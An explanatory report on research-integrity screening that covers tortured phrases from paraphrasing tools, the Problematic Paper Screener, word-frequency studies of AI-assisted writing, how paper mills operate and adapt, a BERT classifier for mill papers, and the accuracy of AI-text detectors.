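A spinner replaces words even when they belong together in a fixed phrase. This does limited damage to ordinary prose. When Cabanac and colleagues gave Spinbot the proverb about the road to hell, one of the results was "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals", which is odd but understandable. The damage is worse for technical terms, because their meaning depends on the exact words. "Signal to noise" is a standard measure in engineering, but "flag to clamor" means nothing, even though a flag can be a signal and a clamor is a noise. Cabanac and colleagues also found "innocent Bayes" for naïve Bayes, a statistical method, and "arbitrary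 get right of passage to" for random access, apparently because the software treated "access" as a verb.

The same tortured phrases keep turning up in different papers. This may be because paraphrasing tools rarely change their vocabulary: *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) cites an earlier finding that about 94% of it doesn't regularly change. Copiers who knew the field could have put the right terms back, so the ones who got caught either didn't know the terms or didn't read their own papers.

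### Thirty phrases and one journal

Cabanac and colleagues found the first tortured phrases by chance, then searched for them to find papers containing others. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the Elsevier journal that ranked first in their search for 30 phrases in May 2021, also had suspicious publication dates. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021, when it was publishing almost three times as many articles as a year before. Cabanac and colleagues estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles. One of them, on nursing after heart valve replacement, included a diagram from a web page about a water-leak detector. None of the 1,078 articles from the journal that the team checked had any comments on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers.

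They also tried an early AI-text detector, built to recognize GPT-2 output, on the abstracts of 389 articles that the journal had accepted within 30 days. It gave 81% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of abstracts from Elsevier journals in general. But 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts scored as high after Google Translate translated them into English. The detector also gave a score of only 0.015 to a passage about football robots with "dark coherent regulators". The tortured phrases were better evidence, because any reader who knew the field could see what was wrong with them.

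### How the Problematic Paper Screener works

The screener that looks for SCIgen's stock phrases also looks for tortured phrases. According to Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener*, it searches 130 million publications every week. Its list of tortured phrases had 276 entries in 2022, when Cabanac and colleagues reported 1,694 matching papers. By the start of 2024, the list had about 4,000 entries and the screener had flagged more than 12,000 papers.

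Some entries are simple phrases, but because spun text varies, others match words that appear near each other. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's FAQ, these words must all be within five words of one another. For example, a search for "128" near "pieces" catches mangled versions of "128 bits". Another entry requires both "profound learning" and "deep learning" in the same article, presumably because someone writing about education might use "profound learning" on its own.

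The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* lists an article only if it contains at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor". Only 3% of the articles with any match meet this threshold. Many of the others must be innocent, since "enormous information" can be normal wording. But the threshold also misses a plagiarist whose paper contains only four of the less obvious phrases.

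People then have to read the flagged papers, because even five phrases can have an innocent explanation. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), which is about tortured phrases in data visualization research, quotes so many that its author expected the screener to flag it and was relying on a human to see why they were there.

This reading is slow. In 2022, users had assessed 744 of the 2,088 suspect papers on the site. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,545 phrases on the list and 18,582 flagged papers. Publishers had retracted only about 2,900 of these papers, or 16%.

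### How well the list finds what it should

The screener depends on Dimensions, a commercial database, to search the text of papers. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues describe a program that searches the text directly, so publishers can run it on manuscripts without a subscription. They compared it with the screener on papers from 2020 to 2022 by Hindawi, a publisher that paper mills had exploited on a large scale. The new program flagged 2,455 papers, 1,948 of which the screener had also flagged.

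They have so far checked 200 results by hand:

| Result | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 100 | Both programs found listed phrases in the same article |
| False positives | 48 | Dimensions had mishandled special characters or figures, or the screener's query was faulty |
| Misses | 52 | The list had faults, or the new program had skipped figures, tables and references |

These figures measure how reliably the software finds the listed phrases, not how many of the flagged papers are fraudulent, because a true positive only required the two programs to agree. The 200 were also the top results, not a random sample. Software faults alone made almost a quarter of them false positives, which is a good reason to open a paper before accusing its authors.

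The phrases came mostly from science and engineering, and the method works less well elsewhere. Clausse and colleagues tried to extend it to the social sciences by looking for abbreviations that no longer fit their full names. A spinner might turn the World Trade Organization into the "World Exchange Association" but leave "(WTO)" after it. Their search of a German archive of social-science texts produced 9,322 suspected cases. They checked 5,048 by hand and found that most were legitimate, such as France's CNRS, whose English name doesn't match its French initials. The search turned up five problematic documents. Terms were also less fixed in the social sciences. The team thought "internal war" was a tortured version of "civil war" until they found that both are genuine concepts.

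The list also constantly needs new phrases, and finding them takes people who know each field. Martel and colleagues tried to automate the search. Their program hides one word of a sentence at a time and has a language model trained on scientific papers predict the missing word. If the model gives the actual word a low probability, the program flags the whole phrase around it. The program found 87% of the tortured phrases in the test, with a precision of 61%. Its mistakes included missing "convoluted neural system" and flagging "brain tumor".

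That is good enough for listing candidates, but an expert still has to check them. Precision would probably be much lower on ordinary papers, where tortured phrases are far rarer than in the test sentences.

### When the evaders changed tools

In February 2022 the *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* published a paper on heart disease that used "attractive resonance" for magnetic resonance. Cabanac flagged it on PubPeer in March 2025, and Sage, the journal's publisher, retracted it in October. Sage said in the retraction notice that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* reports Cabanac's objection that spinners, which are automatic paraphrasing tools, produce these phrases. He could reproduce the paper's phrases with Spinbot but not with language models, and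 the paper had come out nine months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected the retraction in January 2026.

If language models don't produce tortured phrases, even a much longer list of them won't catch a plagiarist who switches from a spinner to ChatGPT. Cabanac's attempt is one expert's experience and not a systematic test, but the result makes sense, because "magnetic resonance" is so common in the text language models are trained on that they are unlikely to break it up. The program of Martel and colleagues can't be much help against the new tools either, since it looks for words that a language model rates as improbable, and language models mostly write probable ones. Cabanac thinks that models may one day pick up tortured phrases from the papers that contain them.

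The phrases should therefore have become rarer in papers written after 2022, but the available counts by year are too patchy to confirm this. Hindawi's counts peaked from 2020 to 2022. By October 13, 2023, the screener had flagged 11,945 papers. Martel and colleagues found that 1,278 of them, about 11%, had come out in 2023, which wasn't over yet.

Even a complete series would be hard to interpret. Databases take time to index new papers, so the count for the latest year is always too low. The phrases on the list come from papers that someone has already read, so the list catches older papers more readily. Some journals that published many papers with tortured phrases have closed, and publishers that screen manuscripts now stop some papers before they appear. These causes would lower the count even if plagiarists still used spinners as often, and none of the published figures separates them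 from a switch to language models. A fairer comparison would apply a fixed list to the same journals, with the same delay after publication, and would include rejected manuscripts.

Tortured phrases didn't disappear quickly. *Year after year* (2024) identifies 172 conference series that published tortured papers in at least two editions. One of the worst published 75 such papers over eight years, starting in 2016. It was therefore publishing them five years before Cabanac and colleagues described the problem, and was still doing so two years afterwards. Clausse and colleagues' five documents from the German archive date from 2023 and 2024, when anyone could have used ChatGPT instead. This may be due to old habits, or to old manuscripts that took a long time to get published.

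Retractions are a poor guide to current use of tortured phrases because they can come years after publication. In October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings for tortured phrases. According to Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026), one of them discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably smart grids and smart homes. The wording of published papers stays the same, so the list will remain useful for cleaning up the literature long after it has stopped catching new plagiarists.

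### Was it a mistake to publish the list?

The screener's phrases are public. Its users include twelve publishers and about as many companies that sell screening software. Most used it for years before saying so publicly. EDP Sciences was citing it in retraction notices by October 2021, and PLOS began doing so in May 2025.

Evaders can also read the list and remove the phrases on it. It's hard to know how many have, since a paper without listed phrases looks the same whether its author removed them or never used a spinner. But publishing the list probably isn't why the method became less useful. People use spinners to save work, and having to repair thousands of possible phrases defeats that purpose. Anyone willing to make an effort could instead use a language model, which leaves no such phrases to repair, and would have done so even if Cabanac had kept the list secret.

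Secrecy would also have had drawbacks. Readers suggest many of the new phrases, and an accused author can see which words were flagged and dispute them. The defenses Cabanac hears are not very convincing. Some authors say the phrases "already exist in the scientific literature", which is true, but often because earlier plagiarists put them there. Others say changing the words helps them avoid "unintentional plagiarism".

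### The rise and fall of "delve"

Language models leave fainter traces than spinners do. A few authors forget to delete obvious leftovers, such as the button label "regenerate response". *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts undeniable cases at a few dozen among several million papers a year. A preference for certain words is much more common. The same study cites research on peer reviews in which some adjectives were ten to thirty times as frequent in 2023 as in earlier years.

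Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, compared such words with more traditional ones of similar meaning in the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in the Scopus database. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers with "delve" rose from 0.07% to 1.05%, while "investigate" rose only from 17.8% to 19.4%. The favored words also appeared together more often. In a collection of full biomedical papers, the share of those with "delve" that also had "underscore" rose from 7% in 2022 to 59% in 2024. The use of AI tools on whole texts would explain this far better than a change in scientific topics.

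Some of the words later became less common. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers and about 14,500 words. They found 796 words that surged after 2022 and 71 that rose and then dropped. "Delve", one of the 71, peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025. This famous example is unusual, since most of the words that surged have not dropped again. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) also finds both patterns and concludes that no stable list of marker words can describe the change.

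Use of "delve" on arXiv began to fall around April 2024, which Geng and Trotta attribute to authors avoiding words that researchers had just named as tell-tale. They note that the words that fell had been named in two papers with 87 and 58 citations by January 2025, whereas "significant", which kept rising, had been named in their own paper, which had only 11. But "significant" may also have kept rising because it is too common to arouse suspicion. Other researchers blamed GPT-4o for the fall of "delve", though OpenAI didn't release that model until May. Models do differ in word choice, though, since most of those that *Beyond Via* tested strongly preferred "furthermore", while GPT-5 Nano did not.

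"Underscore" doesn't fit the simplest version of Geng and Trotta's explanation. Researchers also named it as a ChatGPT word in 2024, but its use kept growing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that in abstracts from the publisher MDPI, "underscore" rose from 1.6% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025, while "delve" fell from 0.3% to 0.1%. Being on a list is evidently not enough to make a word less common. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that authors leave "underscore" in because it sounds natural in a scientific paper. It also never became a joke the way "delve" did.

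In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) checked whether this sort of rise and fall is normal. For each three-year period since 2014, they took the 100 words whose frequency in computer-science abstracts had changed most and separated style words from topic words. Many more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period, while topic words changed much less. This rules out "delve" being an ordinary fashion, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of authors' editing from that of changes in the models.

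It also contains a mathematical model of what authors do once readers start looking for AI text. Each author decides how much of the writing to give to the AI and how much to edit the result. Authors want a good text, but writing and editing take time, and they face a penalty if the tell-tale feature exceeds a threshold. In the model, introducing a detector never increases the tell-tale feature and reduces it for some authors, but it can increase AI use. If authors must edit out the AI's bad habits anyway to escape the penalty, they may as well let it write more and benefit from what it does well. The model assumes that authors know exactly where the threshold is, which is unrealistic for something as vague as a reader's suspicion. But it shows why nobody should take the decline of "delve" as a sign that researchers are using AI less.

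### Why the words can count papers but not convict authors

Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated AI use across 1,121,912 papers without deciding about any one of them. They measured how often words appear in papers from before ChatGPT and in text that a language model had produced from such papers. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched newer papers. With a single word, the calculation would be:

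share of AI-modified sentences = (new rate − human rate) ÷ (AI rate − human rate)

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI-modified ones and 2% of the sentences in this year's papers. The AI-modified share of this year's sentences is then (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. In a collection of 10,000 sentences, the word would appear in 125 of the 2,500 AI-modified sentences and 75 of the 7,500 human ones. It gives a useful estimate for the whole collection, but anyone who treated every sentence containing it as AI-modified would be wrong 75 times out of 200.

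The real method uses many words, so it doesn't depend on "delve". Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. They estimated that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts and 7.7% of those in mathematics abstracts in September 2024. But the method also gave about 2.5% for both fields in November 2022, when almost none of these authors could have used ChatGPT. An error of that size matters little for computer science but would account for about a third of the mathematics figure.

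When the words change, researchers can choose new ones. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) chose a separate set for each year from words that had become unusually common since 2022. It used 66 rare words for 2024 and 69 for 2025, plus a few common ones such as "enhance" and "utilize". The estimated share of abstracts with AI influence rose from 15.3% to 26.9%, even though "delve" was declining elsewhere over the same period. Choosing the words that best separate the years probably raises such estimates a little. The estimates also assume that the engineers' style would otherwise have stayed the same.

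Kobak and colleagues used a similar comparison on more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes in its summary of their work that such studies can reveal a change in style "without assigning authorship to individual papers".

Even a word that strongly suggests AI influence doesn't show what form that influence took. For "underscore", which hardly anyone used in 2021, the study puts the probability that AI influence explains its use in a given MDPI abstract at 97%. For "crucial", which was already common before ChatGPT, the probability is only 58%. These figures assume that AI caused the whole increase in each word's use. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, point out that researchers mostly use language models to improve text they have written themselves, and that those who read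 a lot of AI text may unconsciously adopt its style. An author who writes "underscore" may have had ChatGPT write the paper, asked it to correct the English, or picked up the word from reading recent abstracts. Many journals allow authors to use ChatGPT to correct their English, and nobody could forbid them from picking up words they read.

A tortured phrase is much stronger evidence against an individual than an AI word is, since scientists don't write "flag to clamor" of their own accord and the usual reason for it is to hide copying. Kousha and Thelwall searched Scopus for 2024 papers with at least one of 12 AI words in the title or abstract. Retracted papers were about twice as likely as others to contain one, at 15.8% against 8.1%, but the papers containing one included only 262 that had been retracted and 245,741 that had not. More of those papers will no doubt turn out to be bad, since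 retractions take years, but an editor who treated the words as grounds for suspicion would have had to investigate about one paper in twelve.

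## How did paper mills respond to large-scale screening?

An author who buys a paper doesn't need a spinner or ChatGPT, because someone else writes it. In August 2026, the computer scientist Richard Fateman got an email offering coauthorship of articles intended for prestigious journals. According to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn't the publisher is offering authorship* (2026), the offer came from Springer Journals Online, which shares a name with the well-known publisher but is a different company.

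### What a mill sells

Paper mills mainly sell places in a paper's list of authors. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven of these businesses. At median prices, the first five places on a paper bring in about $3,000: $788 for the first author, then $676, $570, $560 and $420. Prices for the first place ranged from $57 to $5,631. Two of the businesses also sold places on textbooks and patents. COPE, which advises journals on publication ethics, cites an estimate that the places one Russia-based mill offered from 2019 to 2021 were worth $6.5 million in total.

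With this income, a mill can afford evasion that a student can't. Suppose it costs $10,000 to develop templates that get past a publisher's checks. A mill that uses them for 1,000 papers spends $10 per paper, while a student would have to spend the whole sum on one essay. A mill also submits often enough to learn which versions get through, and it can absorb the loss on those that don't.

In *Confronting the inevitable*, Singer (2025) argues that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling toward zero, while peer review remains expensive. If so, the text is becoming the least valuable part of what a paper mill sells, because a customer who could get a passable manuscript from a chatbot is paying the mill mainly to get a paper accepted.

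Mass production makes a mill's papers easier to spot because they share the same patterns. A mill can write one abstract about a molecule and a cancer, then swap in other molecules and cancers. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) examines 5,070 papers on one type of RNA whose titles follow recurring patterns. Journals had retracted 7.5% of them, compared with 6.1% of all papers on non-coding RNA and cancer, so a formulaic title is weak evidence by itself.

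### What publishers check besides the wording

*Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), by the publishers' trade association STM, lists email addresses, author identifiers, references, images and submission patterns among the things publishers now screen. Each can expose a mill even when the text of its papers looks normal.

Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, creates unique email addresses for its submissions. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, note that the country in the address often doesn't match the country of the authors' institutions. Author lists can also look odd. Ozturk, Pirelli and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected offers for more than 4,000 titles or topics from social media and matched 2,062 of them to papers in IEEE conference proceedings. Many of these papers had exactly six authors. Ozturk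 told Berroir (2026), in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*, that the coauthors came from different countries or institutions and had never worked together.

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) linked 2,213 papers that readers had reported for sharing images with one another. The papers formed clusters, and most papers in a cluster came out around the same time and with the same few publishers, as one would expect if a mill made papers in batches from a fixed stock of images. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers.

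References can reveal a mill because some mills sell citations as well as papers. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles, in which the suspect papers had many citations but few readers. Publishers also check reviewers. IOP Publishing uses a tool to find duplicate review reports, which "review mills" submit for multiple papers. The publisher discards these reports and appoints new reviewers.

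Mills may send a manuscript to several journals at once, and no journal can detect this alone because each editor sees only one copy. If a manuscript has a 10% chance of getting past each journal's checks, and the checks fail independently, sending it to seven journals gives it a 52% chance of getting past at least one. Publishers therefore began testing a shared check for duplicate submissions in October 2023. By May 2024, 12 publishers were running 35,000 manuscripts a month through it, and about 1% were duplicates, according to Elsevier's *A community driven boost for research integrity*.

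This check is part of the STM Integrity Hub, a shared screening service launched in May 2022. In September 2025, STM (2025) reported that more than 35 publishers were using the Hub's 15 tools to screen 125,000 papers a month. By June 2026, more than 50 publishers were using 20 tools to screen 200,000 papers a month (STM, 2026). But the reported number of suspected mill papers intercepted was about 1,000 a month both times, which would mean that their share of screened papers fell from 0.8% to 0.5%.

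Mills may have been learning to get past the Hub, but there are other possible explanations. The newer document still gives September 2025 as the date of its data, so STM may not have updated the figure. The publishers that joined later may also attract fewer mill papers. And the figure was never very exact, since it rests on the publishers' own estimates, as AIP Publishing mentions.

Mills can also submit to publishers that don't use the Hub. Only a "limited proportion" of the world's thousands of publishers take part, according to an STM-commissioned report quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). Mills evidently return to journals where they have succeeded before. Chemistry World cites an analysis in which about 2% of submissions to most journals were suspect, compared with up to 46% at journals that had already accepted mill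 papers.

### A classifier for cancer papers

If mills reuse templates, a classifier should be able to learn them. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to recognize mill papers from their titles and abstracts. Their examples of mill papers were 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills. For comparison, they chose an equal number of presumably genuine papers from four leading journals, from Norway, Sweden and Finland, and from the most cited work in Taiwan. The model scores each sentence separately and averages the results.

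Researchers tested the detector on retracted papers it hadn't seen, and on papers in which image experts had found manipulation. It classified 91% of papers correctly in the first test and 93% in the second, with a detection rate of 87% in both. It also flagged 72% of 873 other papers that earlier studies had criticized for wrong or unverifiable cell lines and genetic sequences, though it had no data on those errors.

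The team then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The number of wrongful flags among these depends on the false positive rate, which differed between the tests. The total must satisfy:

flags = (detection rate × mill papers) + (false positive rate × genuine papers)

Since the number of flags and both rates are known, the equation gives the number of mill papers and therefore the number of wrongful flags:

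| Comparison papers wrongly flagged in the test | False positive rate | Mill papers implied | Wrongful flags implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 275 | 4.4% | about 177,000 | about 108,000 (41% of flags) |
| 27 of 3,100 | 0.9% | about 276,000 | about 21,000 (8% of flags) |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that around 30% of the flags are wrong, which would be about 78,000 papers. They assume that 10% of cancer papers come from mills and seem to use the higher of the two error rates.

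The higher false positive rate, 4.4%, can't apply to every part of the literature, because the model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s and 2% of papers from the United States. But even if the lower rate, 0.9%, applies to American papers, roughly four in ten of the American papers it flagged are genuine.

The error rate is much less certain for China, where the model flagged 36% of cancer papers. The comparison papers included few from China, and those used in training came from elite journals. An ordinary paper from a Chinese hospital may look more like a mill's product than a paper in *Cell* does. Scancar and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that 90% of the mill papers the model missed were Chinese, since a model that simply reacted to Chinese authors' English should have caught them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because around 90% of all the mill papers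 tested were probably Chinese too. Chinese papers made up 47% of the two tests combined, and about half of the papers tested were comparison papers, presumably few of them Chinese.

A flag means that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. Scancar and colleagues point out that a genuine paper may be flagged along with the mill paper that copied it. The model also can't show why it flagged a paper, so nobody can inspect the evidence as they could a matched passage or a tortured phrase.

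Three journals are testing the model on submissions, and people make the final decisions. The team has kept the model and its code private, and the journals don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that mills can't use the information to change their templates. This may well slow adaptation, but it also means wrongly flagged authors can't object to the flag.

The share of cancer papers flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The number flagged each year peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the decline: publishers were acting against the mills, mills had changed their templates after generative AI arrived, or PubMed, the database used in the study, hadn't yet listed all the recent papers. The first would mean that screening was working and the second that this detector was becoming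 less effective, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

### Hindawi, and how fast the mills grew

The largest enforcement case so far concerns Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley had bought. Chemistry World reports that Hindawi retracted over 8,000 mill articles in 2023. Scancar and colleagues put the total at nearly 11,000 over two years, during which Wiley also shut down 19 journals.

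Richardson and colleagues examined the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticized papers and found 53 editors who had accepted later-retracted papers significantly more often than chance would explain. They can't tell whether commercial mills were behind this or whether some of the editors belonged to informal networks that weren't run for profit.

The retractions don't seem to have scared mills away from Wiley. Richardson and colleagues cite a March 2024 report that a new screening tool had flagged up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of Wiley's journals. The Hindawi cleanup was well under way by then. Some of those flags must have been wrong, but the rate is far above the usual 2%.

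Hindawi's papers also shaped later detectors. Wiley, mainly through Hindawi, published more of the retracted papers used to train the cancer classifier than any other publisher. A detector trained on retractions learns the templates of mills that publishers have already caught, and it has no examples of mill papers from journals that never investigate.

To see whether enforcement was keeping up, Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers. These are the doubling times they found, with what each would mean over six years:

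| | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| All scientific papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers for which the team could find a publication record. Richardson and colleagues expect that only around 25% will ever be retracted.

The number of suspected papers has grown partly because people have looked for more signs of fraud. The collection includes papers with tortured phrases, for example, which nobody was searching for before 2021. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been common and only its detection new. Their figures are good evidence that retractions lag far behind the papers experts already suspect, but weaker evidence of how fast the mills' real output is growing.

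### Which changes were responses?

The best evidence that a mill responded to detection comes from Russia. One mill posted its contracts online. Each listed a title, an author position and a price, so researchers could search for the titles among published papers. When the mill found out about this, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles based on papers that other people had already published. Only 7,907 of its contracts were real. Matching the whole list to published papers would have led to accusations against thousands of innocent authors, so the mill was attacking the method's precision rather than hiding its own papers. But the fake contracts had a price of zero and no working purchase button, so Richardson, Hong and Abalkina could remove them.

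The researchers also warn that mills are known to change an article's text after advertising it, to protect customers from this kind of matching. The owner of an Indian mill's channel on the messaging app Telegram turned off history export after the researchers had exported the channel's history, which may have been a response or a coincidence.

Mills have also responded to the delisting of journals they use. Scopus and Web of Science, databases that many universities consult when deciding which publications count, sometimes delist a journal for poor quality. A place in that journal is then worth much less to a customer. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow ARDA, a business that guarantees publication in the journals on its list. Scopus later delisted 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals generally. In May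 2021 ARDA dropped a group of journals that Scopus had delisted in 2020 or 2021, then replaced them. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024.

ARDA's behavior is weak evidence of whether mills can evade a classifier, because delisting penalizes journals rather than testing manuscripts. ARDA is also only one business, though Richardson and colleagues think others do the same. But its behavior does show how little a mill may lose when penalties fall only on journals. Scopus and Web of Science each delist about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

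The switch from spun text to language models is harder to attribute to screening, because mills would have had good reason to use ChatGPT even if nobody had been searching for tortured phrases.

Paper mills also moved from invented data to real data. Anyone can download the results of NHANES, a large American health survey, test whether one factor is associated with one disease, and repeat with another pair. With 100 factors and 100 diseases there are 10,000 possible papers, and at the usual 5% significance level about 500 would report an association even if none existed. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

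These papers would pass many of the checks designed for fabricated research because they need no laboratory images and their data are genuine. *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025) calls open data a frontline defense against misconduct. That makes sense when the fraud consists of inventing results, but open data does little against a pointless analysis of a public dataset. Still, Suchak and colleagues' count doesn't separate mills from researchers who wanted a quick publication, and AI tools made these analyses much easier over the same period. So although the change would help mills evade screening, the evidence doesn't show that screening caused it.

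The same is true of recruiting editors. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* says the easiest option for a mill is to place its own person as an editor. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records, 0.25% of the total. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had written papers that it retracted. A closely connected group of them mostly sent their own submissions to one another. This group was active from 2020 to 2023. It started before the Integrity Hub existed, so it can't have been a response to it. Mills may have turned to editors more often since then, but there are no comparable counts for later years.

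Many mills have hardly needed to adapt. Ozturk told Berroir that the groups selling conference papers rarely disguise what they offer, and that some give discounts for buying several papers at once. IEEE often isn't involved in reviewing papers for the conferences it sponsors and receives only the final versions. Ozturk and colleagues traced 23.5% of one conference's papers to advertisements that were visible to anyone in the chat groups where they were posted.

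## How do AI-text detectors work, and how accurate are they on ordinary text?

AI-text detectors use only the text of a document. A publisher that suspects a paper mill can also look at email addresses, images and submission patterns, but a teacher with a single essay usually has no such evidence. There are two main ways to build a detector that works from text alone.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

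A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually one of the likelier ones. A detector can use the same probabilities on a finished text. It goes through the text and looks up how probable a model rates each word, given the words before it. The usual summary of these figures is called perplexity. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

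perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the five words of "The committee approved the budget" the probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.00001, so the perplexity is the fifth root of 100,000, which is 10. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. If the last word were "trombone" instead, with a probability of 0.000002, the perplexity would be 100.

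Language models mostly write probable words, so low perplexity suggests that a text is AI-generated. According to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the first version of GPTZero, a well-known commercial detector, combined perplexity with a measure of how much it varies across a text. This kind of detector needs no training examples, but it rarely has access to the model that may have written the text, so it has to measure perplexity with a different one. Predictable human writing can also have low perplexity. Emi and Spero give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which looks like AI text to such a detector because it is in language models' training data.

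### Training a classifier on pairs

The other design learns the difference from examples. Emi and Spero work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector that NeurIPS used. They started with a pool of about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier. For each text they picked, they had a language model write a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. For a student essay, the model might first suggest a title and then write a new essay for that title. The matching matters because a classifier trained on human restaurant reviews and AI essays could learn to distinguish reviews from essays instead of human from AI writing.

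Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping. Even with a million examples, accuracy didn't get past 98%, probably because most pairs were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the classifier on the rest of the human pool and collected texts it wrongly flagged. They had models write counterparts to those texts, added both to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated this for as long as it helped. On human texts they had set aside, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

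That is the vendor's own figure, and it depends heavily on the mix of texts. The pool contained 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, which were too few for the retraining step.

### The verdicts of 2023

OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, a university that checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 written by students. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its "low rate of accuracy".

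That spring, several of the researchers who had tested similarity checkers in 2020 tested 14 AI-text detectors and judged them neither accurate nor reliable. No detector reached 80% accuracy overall, but a third of the 54 texts were ChatGPT output that someone had edited or paraphrased, which lowered the scores. On average, the detectors were right about 96% of ordinary human texts and 74% of untouched ChatGPT texts.

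Turnitin's detector performed best, with no mistakes on untouched ChatGPT texts and no false positives. The lack of false positives is limited evidence of accuracy, because the test included only 18 human texts, nine of them machine-translated. A detector that wrongly flags one in ten human texts would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. Turnitin had also offered the researchers access and knew that the texts belonged to a test.

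### Setting the false positive rate first

In the next big test, which was much larger, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI with a free one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Both researchers work at the University of Chicago, which funded the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, along with a Google research program. They declare no conflict of interest.

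The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average lengths ranged from about 80 words for the Amazon reviews to almost 1,000 for the novel excerpts. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote 1,992 passages to match.

A score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit and compare how much AI text each one misses. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4, the model whose text was hardest for GPTZero and OriginalityAI to detect.

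| Detector | False positive rate at threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed at threshold 0.5 | Missed with a 0.5% limit on false positives | Missed with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 2.2% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 2.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
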